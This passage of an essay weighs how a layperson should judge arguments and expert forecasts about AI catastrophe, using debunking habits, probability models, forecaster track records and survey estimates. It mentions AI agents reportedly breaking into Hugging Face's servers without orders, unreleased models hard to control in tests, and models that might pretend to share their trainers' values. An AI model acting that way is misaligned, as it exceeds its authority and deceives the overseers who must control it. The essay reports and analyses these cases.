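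Some warnings about specific facts could also be fair to both sides. Worried and sceptical specialists could agree that OpenAI did not order its agents to attack Hugging Face, and that most AI researchers don't think extinction is more likely than not. Such corrections wouldn't resolve the disputed premises, but there is some evidence that they work better than general warnings. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* pooled experiments with about 28,000 people and found a small average effect (0.16 standard deviations), and PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* reports that checking particular claims did better than encouraging scepticism in general.

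### Defences that don't assume an answer

A layperson who doesn't want either side to train her can use habits that work the same way whatever an argument's conclusion. Signal detection is a way to compare these habits, because a habit improves her judgement only if it stops more unsound arguments than sound ones.

Looking for the best rebuttal has the most support, since debates between AI advisers improved people's accuracy slightly and a single adviser didn't. Before she became wary, our reader accepted 80% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones. Suppose she now reads a rebuttal to every argument that convinces her, and changes her mind about 30% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones. She then accepts 56% of sound arguments and 24% of unsound ones, and her discrimination rises from 0.59 to 0.86. But if she changes her mind half the time whether or not the original argument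 was sound, she accepts 40% and 30%, and her discrimination falls to 0.27. Alexander's experience with Velikovsky's critics resembled this second case. Rebuttals are most likely to help when they contain something she can check, such as a missing fact or a changed meaning.

Fact-checkers use a quicker version of this, called lateral reading, in which they leave a page early and look up what others say about it. *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* lists lateral reading, along with knowledge of the subject, among the skills worth teaching students. Lateral reading would have exposed the chatbot's invented sources in a minute. But if she used it to check Carlsmith's third premise, she would only find more people who disagree.

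Waiting is easier still, and it lets the excitement of a good argument wear off, as most of the AI's effect did after its contest with champion debaters. But the effect of sound arguments presumably fades too, so if nothing else happens while she waits, she only becomes harder to persuade. Waiting improves her judgement if critics use the time to find mistakes or new evidence arrives. She could decide beforehand what evidence would change her mind and when she will look again, so that she doesn't put it off indefinitely. Waiting suits a dispute about the Bronze Age better than a warning with a deadline, such as the one about the coronavirus in January 2020.

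The last habit is to explain the argument step by step in one's own words. This can reduce the illusion of explanatory depth and makes a missing step easier to notice, whether the claim is that AI systems would resist being switched off or that someone would simply unplug them. But explaining an argument does little to test its premises. Leroy Ellenberger could presumably explain Velikovsky's theory very well when he believed it. It would help to have a listener who disagrees and asks for evidence for each premise.

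## When is relying on proxies more accurate than judging the argument?

None of these habits makes a layperson a good judge of a field she doesn't know. She could instead set the argument aside and ask what specialists or successful forecasters believe. Whether that brings her closer to the truth depends on how often she is right, how often they are, and whether they tend to make the same mistakes she does.

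### A simple model

Suppose a question has two possible answers that seem equally likely at the start, and our reader picks the right one 55% of the time using her own judgement. That is slightly below the 58% implied by the experiments on evidence, because those tested whether people could tell good evidence from poor, which is easier than telling whether a conclusion is true. Assume also that a proxy, such as the majority view among specialists, is right 70% of the time, and that its mistakes are independent of hers.

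When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the proxy is right and she is wrong is 0.70 × 0.45, or 31.5%. The chance that she is right and the proxy is wrong is 0.55 × 0.30, or 16.5%. They disagree 48% of the time, and the proxy is right in about 66% of those cases. She should side with the proxy whenever they disagree, so her own judgement never changes her verdict. It affects only her confidence, which should be 74% when they agree and about 66% when they disagree.

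This advice is hard to follow because the proxy looks wrong to her whenever she disagrees with it. If she follows her own judgment in half of those cases, her overall accuracy falls from 70% to 62.5%.

Her judgement matters more when proxies conflict. Two independent proxies that are each right 70% of the time will disagree on 42% of questions, and their evidence then cancels out. If she breaks these ties with her own judgement, which is still right only 55% of the time, her overall accuracy rises from 70% to about 72%.

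| Situation | Answer she should accept | Chance it is right |
|---|---|---|
| One proxy, and she agrees | The shared one | 74% |
| One proxy, and she disagrees | The proxy's | 66% |
| Two proxies agree, and so does she | The shared one | 87% |
| Two proxies agree, and she doesn't | The proxies' | 82% |
| Two proxies conflict | Her own | 55% |

The figures are invented, and a real reader doesn't know her own accuracy, let alone a specialist's. But whatever the figures are, the rule with one proxy is to side with whoever is right more often, the reader or the specialist.

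### Where the model goes wrong

A reader who formed her opinion from a specialist's book will tend to make the specialist's mistakes. In the extreme case, she is wrong whenever the proxy is wrong, and on another 15% of questions as well. They then agree on 85% of questions, but their shared answer is right only 65% of the time, compared with about 70% for the proxy's answers overall. Agreeing with the proxy therefore shouldn't reassure her at all.

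Specialists can copy each other's mistakes. If five specialists are each right 60% of the time and judge independently, the majority is right 68% of the time, but only 60% of the time if four of them follow the fifth. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén has argued that experts' testimony is more reliable when they think for themselves, so they should do so even if other people needn't.

The reader also has to find the right experts. Suppose she has a 60% chance of picking a real specialist, who is right 70% of the time, and a 40% chance of picking a plausible crank, who is right 30% of the time. Deferring then gives her the right answer 54% of the time, which is slightly worse than trusting herself. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, discusses fields where this problem is especially bad, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls cognitive islands. Outsiders can often test experts indirectly,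 for example by seeing whether a mechanic's repairs keep a car running, but on a cognitive island they have no such test, and only an expert can recognise the other experts.

AI risk is partly like this. Anyone can see whether a company's model works, but that doesn't show who understands the dangers of a system nobody has built. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, most of the AI experts barely knew the main safety concepts, while the most worried experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others.

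Finally, a proxy can be accurate about a different question from the one a layperson wants answered. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts and forecasters. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum (2025) pointed out that the Institute asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description, rather than how likely each one was. An expert who thinks rapid progress is 30% likely, and expects the whole panel to recognise it if it happens, could reasonably answer 30%, as an average over possible outcomes, or 0%, as the single most likely result. A layperson who read the answers as probabilities might think that experts disagreed when they didn't.

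### The case for deferring

Matheson quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who wrote bluntly in 1985 that people shouldn't make up their own minds on a subject that has experts unless they become experts first. Michael Huemer turned this into an argument about accuracy in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005). He imagines an ordinary person facing a public controversy, who can adopt the view of most experts (credulity), give up on finding the answer (scepticism) or assess the evidence herself (critical thinking).

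Huemer argues that critical thinking is never the best approach in a normal case, although nearly every textbook recommends it. If the experts largely agree, a layperson who thinks critically and reaches the same answer gains nothing. If she reaches a different answer, she is probably mistaken, since the experts know more and have spent longer on the question. If she can't decide, she misses the answer she could have taken from them. If the experts don't agree, a typical expert isn't reliable on the question, so she probably isn't either and should suspend judgement.

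He also describes a sincere student who has passed a course in critical thinking, studied a difficult question about the nature of morality and reached a conclusion. Few professors would adopt that conclusion on the student's word. But if they don't think the student's methods are reliable enough to convince them, it is hard to see why those methods should convince the student. Having seen the arguments doesn't set the student apart, because plenty of other people have seen them and concluded something else.

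Huemer argues that a layperson who consults the experts and also weighs the arguments would gain almost nothing, because her own opinion would deserve so little weight, and that she would be tempted to give it too much. The model supports both points. Adding her own assessment of the arguments to a single proxy never improves her verdict, and backing herself half the time lowers her accuracy by 7.5 points.

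Huemer's advice to suspend judgement when experts disagree is less secure. If a layperson is right 55% of the time, her own opinion is still some evidence when the proxies cancel out. But Huemer could answer that questions that divide experts are harder than average, so someone who is right 55% of the time in general may do no better than chance on them.

Other philosophers have objected that Huemer caricatures the critical thinker as someone who ignores what experts believe. They add that trusting people sensibly also takes critical thinking, since a layperson has to decide whom to trust. This is right, but it means she evaluates the people making the argument instead of the argument itself, which is most of what Huemer wanted.

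Huemer allows exceptions for most decisions in a person's private life, which nobody else has studied, and for cases where experts are so biased that their knowledge doesn't help them. The second exception favours a layperson only if she is less biased than the experts. She might suspect that AI company researchers have shares to protect and that safety researchers would lose their funding if the danger turned out to be small. These are fair reasons to trust each group less, but they give her reason to trust herself more only if she thinks she has no stake in the answer and can follow the technical work.

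### What thinking for oneself is good for

Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, agrees that accepting expert testimony is far more reliable than lay research. He thinks people who do their own research are likely to end up knowing less, but tend to understand the subject better. Matheson also values understanding. He gives the example of a logic student who believes a rule because her professor says it is valid, and one night sees for herself why it has to be. Her belief was already true, but nobody else could have given her that understanding.

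Matheson's other main reason concerns accuracy over time. Bill believes butter is healthier than margarine because a reliable friend told him so. He then hears that some nutrition studies were badly flawed, but he can't tell whether this matters because he doesn't know whether his friend relied on them. Someone who believes there is a 5% chance of AI catastrophe because of the 2023 survey is in the same position after the Hugging Face attack. If she has also read Carlsmith, she can see that the attack bears heavily on his first two premises and hardly at all on the fifth.

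Neither philosopher thinks a person who works through the arguments should believe whatever they seem to support. Matheson objects only to *mere* deference, which is accepting the experts' answer without ever looking at their reasons. Levy recommends exploring a subject dogmatically, which means expecting from the start that you won't be able to confirm the experts' view or refute its rivals. Alexander does something similar with new theories of the Bronze Age.

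### Does argument screen off authority?

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives authority a smaller role. He argues that experts tend to believe true things because good arguments exist for them, so an expert's belief is evidence only because it suggests that there is a good argument somewhere. Someone who already has the argument learns almost nothing more from the fact that an expert accepts it. Statisticians call this screening off. In Yudkowsky's example, a sprinkler runs for part of the night and makes the pavement slippery. Knowing that it is night makes a slippery pavement more likely, but once you know that the sprinkler is on, the time of day tells you nothing more. In symbols:

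P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

Yudkowsky adds the condition that the listener must be able to understand the technical arguments. He also admits that authority never becomes completely irrelevant, because a real expert is more likely to know about evidence that the argument leaves out, and may have intuitions that took thirty years to develop.

A layperson usually can't observe how good an argument is, only how good it seems to her. Suppose that half the arguments on a subject are sound, that a specialist classifies 90% of arguments correctly and the layperson 60%, and that their mistakes are independent. When an argument seems sound to her, the chance that it is sound is 93% if the specialist accepts it and 14% if the specialist rejects it, so the specialist's opinion matters far more than hers. If she could classify 99% of arguments correctly,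 the two figures would be 99.9% and 92%, and she could mostly ignore the specialist.

Yudkowsky's claim is true for people who can fully assess an argument, and becomes less true the less able they are to assess it. It can also hold for only some parts of an argument. A reader who notices that "goal" changes its meaning halfway through doesn't need an expert to confirm it, but she does need one to tell her whether current training methods tend to produce goals of the dangerous kind.

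### Looking it up

When people can't settle a claim by thinking about it, they usually search online, both for evidence to judge and for sources to trust. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested whether searching helps by asking people to rate the accuracy of recent news stories and encouraging some of them to search online first.

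Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* reports that in an experiment with 3,006 participants, those encouraged to search for information about false stories were 19% more likely to rate them as true. If 30 people in 100 would have believed a story anyway, a 19% increase would make it about 36. Four further experiments gave consistent results. The effect was concentrated among people whose search engines returned low-quality information.

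Aslett and colleagues also found that searching made people more likely to believe *true* stories from low-quality sources, so at least part of the effect looks like a change in response bias. Finding other pages about an obscure story makes it seem more credible, whether or not it is true.

This is evidence against doing one's own research the way most people do it, but it hardly supports relying on proxies. The people who went wrong had in effect used whichever websites came up first as proxies, and those were bad ones. The study also used new stories, for which careful reporting may have been scarce, whereas anyone who looks up the case for AI catastrophe will find Carlsmith and Grace as well as rubbish. Still, a search for "AI will kill everyone" will probably bring up different authorities from a search for "AI doom debunked", and each set may seem to confirm what the reader was already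 inclined to believe.

### How well have the forecasters done on AI?

Superforecasters seem like an ideal proxy because they have a record of being right. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and specialists on 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the predictions on the first 38 questions with known answers.

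The superforecasters and the specialists both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across that result and the results of three standard tests of language models, the superforecasters had given the outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the specialists 24.6%.

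The olympiad result alone favours the specialists by a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 (8.6 to 2.3). Multiplying the ratios for all four results, which gives about 65, would overstate the evidence because a single surprise about the speed of AI progress probably explains all four.

Over all 38 questions, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, because the specialists' readiness to expect progress made them less accurate on some questions. For example, they predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

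Educated members of the public did much worse, with a score that would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. This is some of the best evidence that a layperson should prefer a proxy to her own guess. But individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat a formula that simply extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but there was no sign that it beat the formula either. For questions like these, extending the trend would have been as good a proxy as consulting a superforecaster, and much easier.

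Accuracy on the 38 questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe, so a reader can't use this record to choose between the optimists and the pessimists.

Later forecasts were also too slow. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The experts gave those answers in August and September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems, which its AI agents had found. An expert who spread the 60% evenly over the years to 2040 would have given the first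 year about a 4% chance. Unlikely things do happen, so this was not a large error, but it was in the same direction as the others.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares how well several groups predicted AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they expected something in six months, it usually took six to eighteen months. Todd's own forecasts were also wrong. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but it reached 94% by September.

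Some of the people most worried about AI made the opposite mistake and predicted progress that was too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI systems taking over their own development within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. On speed alone, the scenario would still have been a better guide than the superforecasters.

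That doesn't make them, or the heads of AI companies, better guides to everything, because someone can be good at predicting what AI will be able to do in a laboratory but bad at predicting its effects on the world. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

Good forecasters do learn from their mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes an April and May 2026 round of the LEAP survey, which asked people to place AI's importance in 2040 on a ten-level scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity an 8. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average had risen by 0.39 levels, the experts' by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07. Assuming that AI will outperform top professionals at nearly all desk work this century, the superforecasters now expected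 this to happen in 2047 and the experts in 2050. The superforecasters may still have updated too slowly. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would be able to do, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.5 hours. METR measured one at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

AI forecasting programs now give laypeople a cheaper proxy. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best programs, and the difference was far from statistically significant. A team of all 274 programs did much worse, so the choice of program matters. Alexander is enthusiastic about these programs in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), but he adds that nobody knows how fast their accuracy declines on less ordinary questions. Whether AI will permanently take control from humanity is an extremely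 unusual forecasting question.

### Taking the AI case one step at a time

A proxy can be good on one step of an argument and useless on the next, so it makes little sense to choose one for the whole argument. Whether a proxy is more accurate than judging the argument directly varies considerably across Carlsmith's premises.

The reader can now judge his first two claims, that capable planning systems are possible and that companies have reasons to build them, more accurately than she could by relying on many proxies. She doesn't need to reason better than superforecasters to do this, because their 2022 forecasts and the 2023 survey came before the events of July 2026, and she can read METR's report. She should check a fact herself when it is easy to check and too recent to be included in the experts' published views.

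Premise 3 is about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways. It includes many narrower technical questions, such as whether a particular test would reveal that a model is only pretending to share its trainers' values. If specialists agree about one of these, she should believe them, since she has hardly any chance of spotting a mistake they all missed. But they disagree about the premise as a whole, and it isn't clear which specialists count. This is the tie in the last row of the table. If she is right 55% of the time, her reading of the arguments should move her from even odds to 55%. Huemer's worry applies fully here, so the true figure could easily be 50%.

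Premise 4 depends partly on whether governments and rival companies respond to early failures. Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting what governments and other institutions would do in the next year or two, and they soon found out whether they were right. A good forecaster or forecasting program will almost certainly be better at predicting whether a particular law will pass by next summer than a layperson relying on a persuasive essay. The advantage shrinks for events further in the future.

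Nobody has a track record on premise 5, that the damage would grow until humanity permanently lost power. The proxies are also much further apart than the yes-or-no model allows. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, the concerned group ended at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12% for the whole risk by 2100, so their odds differ by a factor of about 200. Much of that gap comes from the later steps. A lay reader's judgement, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 or perhaps 1.4, might make her lean slightly towards one group, but it is too weak to show that the other is wrong.

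Premise 6 is that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe. This is a moral judgement, and being good at forecasting does not give anyone special authority on it.

A reader who takes her probability for each premise from a different source may count the same reason for optimism twice. An economist might give premise 4 a low probability because companies will fix early failures before they do much damage, and a security expert might give premise 5 a low probability for the same reason. If she multiplies those two probabilities, she ends up more optimistic than either expert.

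## What should a layperson believe after declining to judge?

A reader who refuses to be persuaded by an argument keeps the estimate she had before she heard it, whether that was a 0.5% chance of AI catastrophe or 24%, the average in AI Impacts' poll of Americans. Two readers can therefore follow Alexander's advice equally well even though one thinks catastrophe is almost fifty times as likely as the other does.

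The advice to "stick with your prior" is even less help to someone who doesn't have one. Many people have never put a probability on AI catastrophe until a pollster asks, and then their answers depend partly on whether they see a text box or a row of buttons. Others have a prior that came from a film, or from an argument they heard years ago and never examined. Someone who distrusts her judgement of arguments has no reason to trust the ones she heard first. So she has to choose a fallback belief, which is what she will believe about the question after declining to judge the arguments.

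### Life as usual

The obvious choice is to expect life to go on much as before, since it usually has. That is a forecast about AI, even though it feels like having no opinion, and most forecasters disagree with it. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI will be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 70% chance that it will matter at least as much as electricity, including an 11% chance that it will rank with the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers.

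AI poses some risk even if it progresses slowly. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's estimates of the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median expert puts this at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and at 10% if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The slower scenario already looks doubtful. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

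### No opinion, or an even split

She could suspend judgement instead, as Huemer recommends when experts disagree. One way is to hold a range of probabilities without picking one, but a range that includes nearly all the experts is too wide to be much use. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, points out that the middle 90% of answers to one version of the extinction question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers ran from 0% to 70%. Alexander could have suspended judgement about the Bronze Age indefinitely without having to act on the question, but she still has to decide whether to sign a petition or vote for a candidate who wants stricter rules, and each choice makes more sense at some probabilities than at others.

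A layperson who declines to judge the arguments could still get a number by splitting the probability evenly. This applies what philosophers call the principle of indifference, under which someone with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should give them equal probabilities. AI either causes a catastrophe or doesn't, so each outcome would get 50%.

If a layperson gives every possibility an equal chance, the probability of catastrophe depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she lists extinction, permanent loss of control and neither, catastrophe gets two of the three shares, or 67%. Kauk's study sorts catastrophes by four causes (loss of control, an AI race, organisational failures and malicious use). If she adds "no catastrophe" as a fifth possibility, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and giving each a 50% chance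 produces 1.6%. But she could also count seven possibilities, since the argument could first fail at any of the six premises or hold all the way through, and then the chance that it holds is one in seven, or 14%.

The principle of indifference works for dice because the faces are alike, but nothing makes "extinction" and "neither" alike in that way. The principle would also have had Alexander assign a 50% chance to each of his four incompatible explanations of Noah's Flood, for an impossible total of 200%.

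### What AI researchers think

Most people who decline to judge probably intend to defer to the experts, and the usual source for the experts' view is the 2023 survey. In it, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", answering the version of the question that Kestin and Soares adapted for their Harvard audience. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

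For example, suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%. The median, or middle answer, is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, both as in the survey. If the highest answer were 90% instead, the median would still be 5%, but the mean would rise to 21.6%.

The median therefore suits someone who wants to know what a typical researcher thinks, or who suspects that the highest estimates come from carelessness or from a few people with an obsession. It supports treating catastrophe as unlikely, with a chance of about 1 in 20. Someone who thinks any of the researchers might be right, and can't tell which, should stay closer to the mean. If she picked one of the five at random and adopted that person's estimate, her overall chance of catastrophe would be 16.2%, or about 1 in 6. A reader who can't tell good reasoning from bad seems closer to this second position, because ignoring how high the worried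 researchers' estimates go is a judgement about those researchers. But a survey of more than a thousand people will always include some who misread the question, and their answers can strongly affect the mean.

The majority view is also hard to identify. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published version of the survey, reports that 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, so whether they were a majority depends on how the question was worded.

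Critics disagree about which way the survey errs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, while a Scientific American headline reads "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks". The survey is also old. AI Impacts ran it again in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The 5% that people usually quote dates from before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and AI systems began solving famous problems in mathematics.

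### Newer figures, and averages

The largest recent study of expert opinion is more useful for setting priorities than for estimating a probability. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them each other's answers and reasons between rounds. The experts gave about a 17% chance that AI misalignment, meaning systems that pursue goals people didn't intend, would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes extra precautions. That figure is less alarming than it looks next to 5%, because "catastrophe" here included a loss of $100 billion, which is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina. The experts were also volunteers who rated only the risks they specialised in.

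When everyone could choose three top concerns from all 24 risks, 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 24% the concentration of power and 22% disinformation. No risk reached 30%, so a layperson who wants to share the experts' concerns would have to worry a little about many risks.

She might prefer to average the estimates of specialists and forecasters, since the two groups have different strengths. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.38% chance and the median specialist gave it 3%. The gap was much larger in its eight-week project, which ended with a concerned group at 20% and a sceptical one at 0.12%. The ordinary average of those two is 10%. If she instead multiplies the odds together and takes the square root, she gets 1.7%. This method treats a tenfold difference in odds as equally large anywhere on the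 scale. Hardly any participants believed either number, and she would have to choose between the methods herself.

More and more people will ask a chatbot. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers vary far less than the researchers' do, but they aren't independent. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers largely echo what people have written, including published polls. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Better models may have some information about their own abilities, or they may just have absorbed the polls differently.

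### The people around her

The remaining option is the view of her own community, which she probably holds already. Communities differ a great deal, even within one university. Kestin and Soares compare how many people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The share was 70% among American voters in 2023, about 40% among Harvard undergraduates in 2024, and 93% in the audience at Harvard before Soares spoke in 2026.

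The general public's mood is also easy to misread, because the public is more pessimistic than experts about AI's overall effect but thinks a disaster is less likely. Only 42% of Americans outside the expert panel expect AI's overall effect on the country to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. Yet they gave a 35% chance that AI will cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%.

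| Fallback belief | Chance of catastrophe | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Life as usual | 2% | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow (experts, 2026) |
| Suspended judgement | None, or 0% to 70% | Middle 90% of AI researchers, 2023 |
| Even split | 1.6% to 80% | Depends on how she divides the possibilities |
| AI researchers | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) | Extinction or similar disempowerment, 2023 |
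| Experts, if progress is rapid | 10% | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 (2026) |
| Average of concerned and sceptical groups | 1.7% or 10% | Existential catastrophe by 2100, 2023 |
| Chatbots | 10% | Same question as the researchers, 2026 |
| American public | 11% (median), 24% (mean) | Extinction or substantial disempowerment, if very advanced AI arrives |
| Audience at a book event | 50% | Same as the researchers, if companies proceed unimpeded (2026) |

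These figures measure different things, so the gaps between them aren't precise. A layperson has the most reason to rely on the figures from researchers and forecasters, who know more than she does or have a record she can check. Those figures mostly fall between 2% and 16%. If she wants a single number, 5% is defensible but somewhat out of date. The even split is the worst option because she can get almost any answer from it.

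### When the weird view changes

Alexander's ordinary person needs none of these numbers, because he never accepts a belief that sounds weird. When Alexander described this rule in 2013, a person following it would clearly have rejected the idea of AI taking over the world. But what sounds weird depends on what the people around you say. Kestin and Soares note that in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By 2026 some of them were talking about slowing AI down.

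The employees' letter of July 2026 asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. In November, Mills reported, from more than two dozen sources, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be safely released.

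Some insiders have given alarming estimates too, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

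So the rule that once led people to dismiss the danger may now lead some of them to worry, depending on the claim and the people around them. It is now ordinary to say that AI could be very dangerous and its makers should be careful, but not that everyone will probably be dead in ten years. Even inside the companies, most people haven't signed anything. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi, 2026) quotes a count from the evening the letter came out, when about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, though a much larger share of the best-known names had. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the letter asks only for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary, so a person could sign it and still think catastrophe very unlikely.

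The change may itself be evidence. If statements like these have a likelihood ratio of 2, they should raise a layperson's estimate from 5% to 9.5%. The true ratio might instead be 1.1 or 5, depending on why people spoke up.

Some reasons would make it low. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public when he called for a slowdown. A leading company might welcome rules that stop others from catching up, and talk of dangerous power can make a product sound impressive. People also copy each other, so once a few famous names have signed a letter, further signatures are weaker evidence. And a reporter looking into safety fears will mostly hear from frightened employees.

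Other reasons would make it higher. Staff can see unreleased models that a layperson can't. Mills' sources said that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and the companies don't deny this in the replies Mills quotes. It also matters when somebody gives something up. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed training a model, which costs money, unlike writing an essay.

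She should be careful not to count the same evidence twice, though. Altman said the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". If she has already raised her estimate because of the attack, learning that it alarmed Altman should hardly raise it further. Employees' reports about models she can't see are new evidence to her, so she should give them more weight.

This reasoning differs from the weirdness rule. Under that rule, she would change her mind as soon as worry became respectable, for whatever reason, and change back if worry went out of fashion.

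### Believing 5% and acting on it

Someone who settles on a 5% chance of catastrophe believes it probably won't happen. She may still have good reason to guard against it, just as a homeowner who doesn't expect a fire has good reason to keep her insurance.

Whether slowing AI down is worthwhile can depend on which probability of catastrophe a layperson accepts. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive. A 5% chance of that amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Suppose also that if AI were delayed by a year, 10 million people would die of diseases it would otherwise have cured in time. That figure is invented, but a delay would cause some such deaths if Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. With these figures, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.125 percentage points.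 For someone who accepts the sceptical forecasters' 0.12%, the whole risk amounts to 9.6 million expected deaths, so the delay wouldn't be worth it even if it removed the risk completely.

Her choice of fallback belief therefore matters a lot for expensive measures but much less for cheap ones. Cheap measures, such as letting outsiders test models before release, could be worth taking at any figure in the table if they work. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. But they define catastrophe broadly, so this supports caution about AI in general more than fear of a takeover.

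The probability also depends on what people do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. The experts in the Delphi study seem to agree, since they thought sensible, affordable precautions would cut the misalignment risk from about 17% to 9%. A researcher who answered 5% in 2023 may have assumed that people would take precautions. It would therefore be a mistake to skip precautions because 5% seems low enough and still believe the risk is 5%.

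### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a probability by an enormous harm can also go badly wrong. In Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named in 2007, the mugger might demand $10 and threaten to kill a quadrillion people in another universe by magic. You think there is only a one in a trillion chance that he can do it. But a trillionth of a quadrillion is 1,000, so paying him $10 saves 1,000 lives in expectation. If you lower your probability to avoid that conclusion, he can threaten more people. Anyone who always follows this arithmetic will pay any stranger who makes a large enough threat.

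At 5%, the case for AI precautions differs from the mugger's trick, though some people think they are the same. The mugger has to invent victims, because a one in a trillion chance of killing all 8 billion living people amounts to less than a hundredth of an expected death. The calculation about delaying AI counted only people alive today. The only support for the mugger's threat is that he made it, whereas the 5% comes from people who work on the technology, and AI agents have already broken into a company's servers without orders. Even the sceptics' 0.12% is about 1 in 800, and people routinely take precautions against smaller risks.

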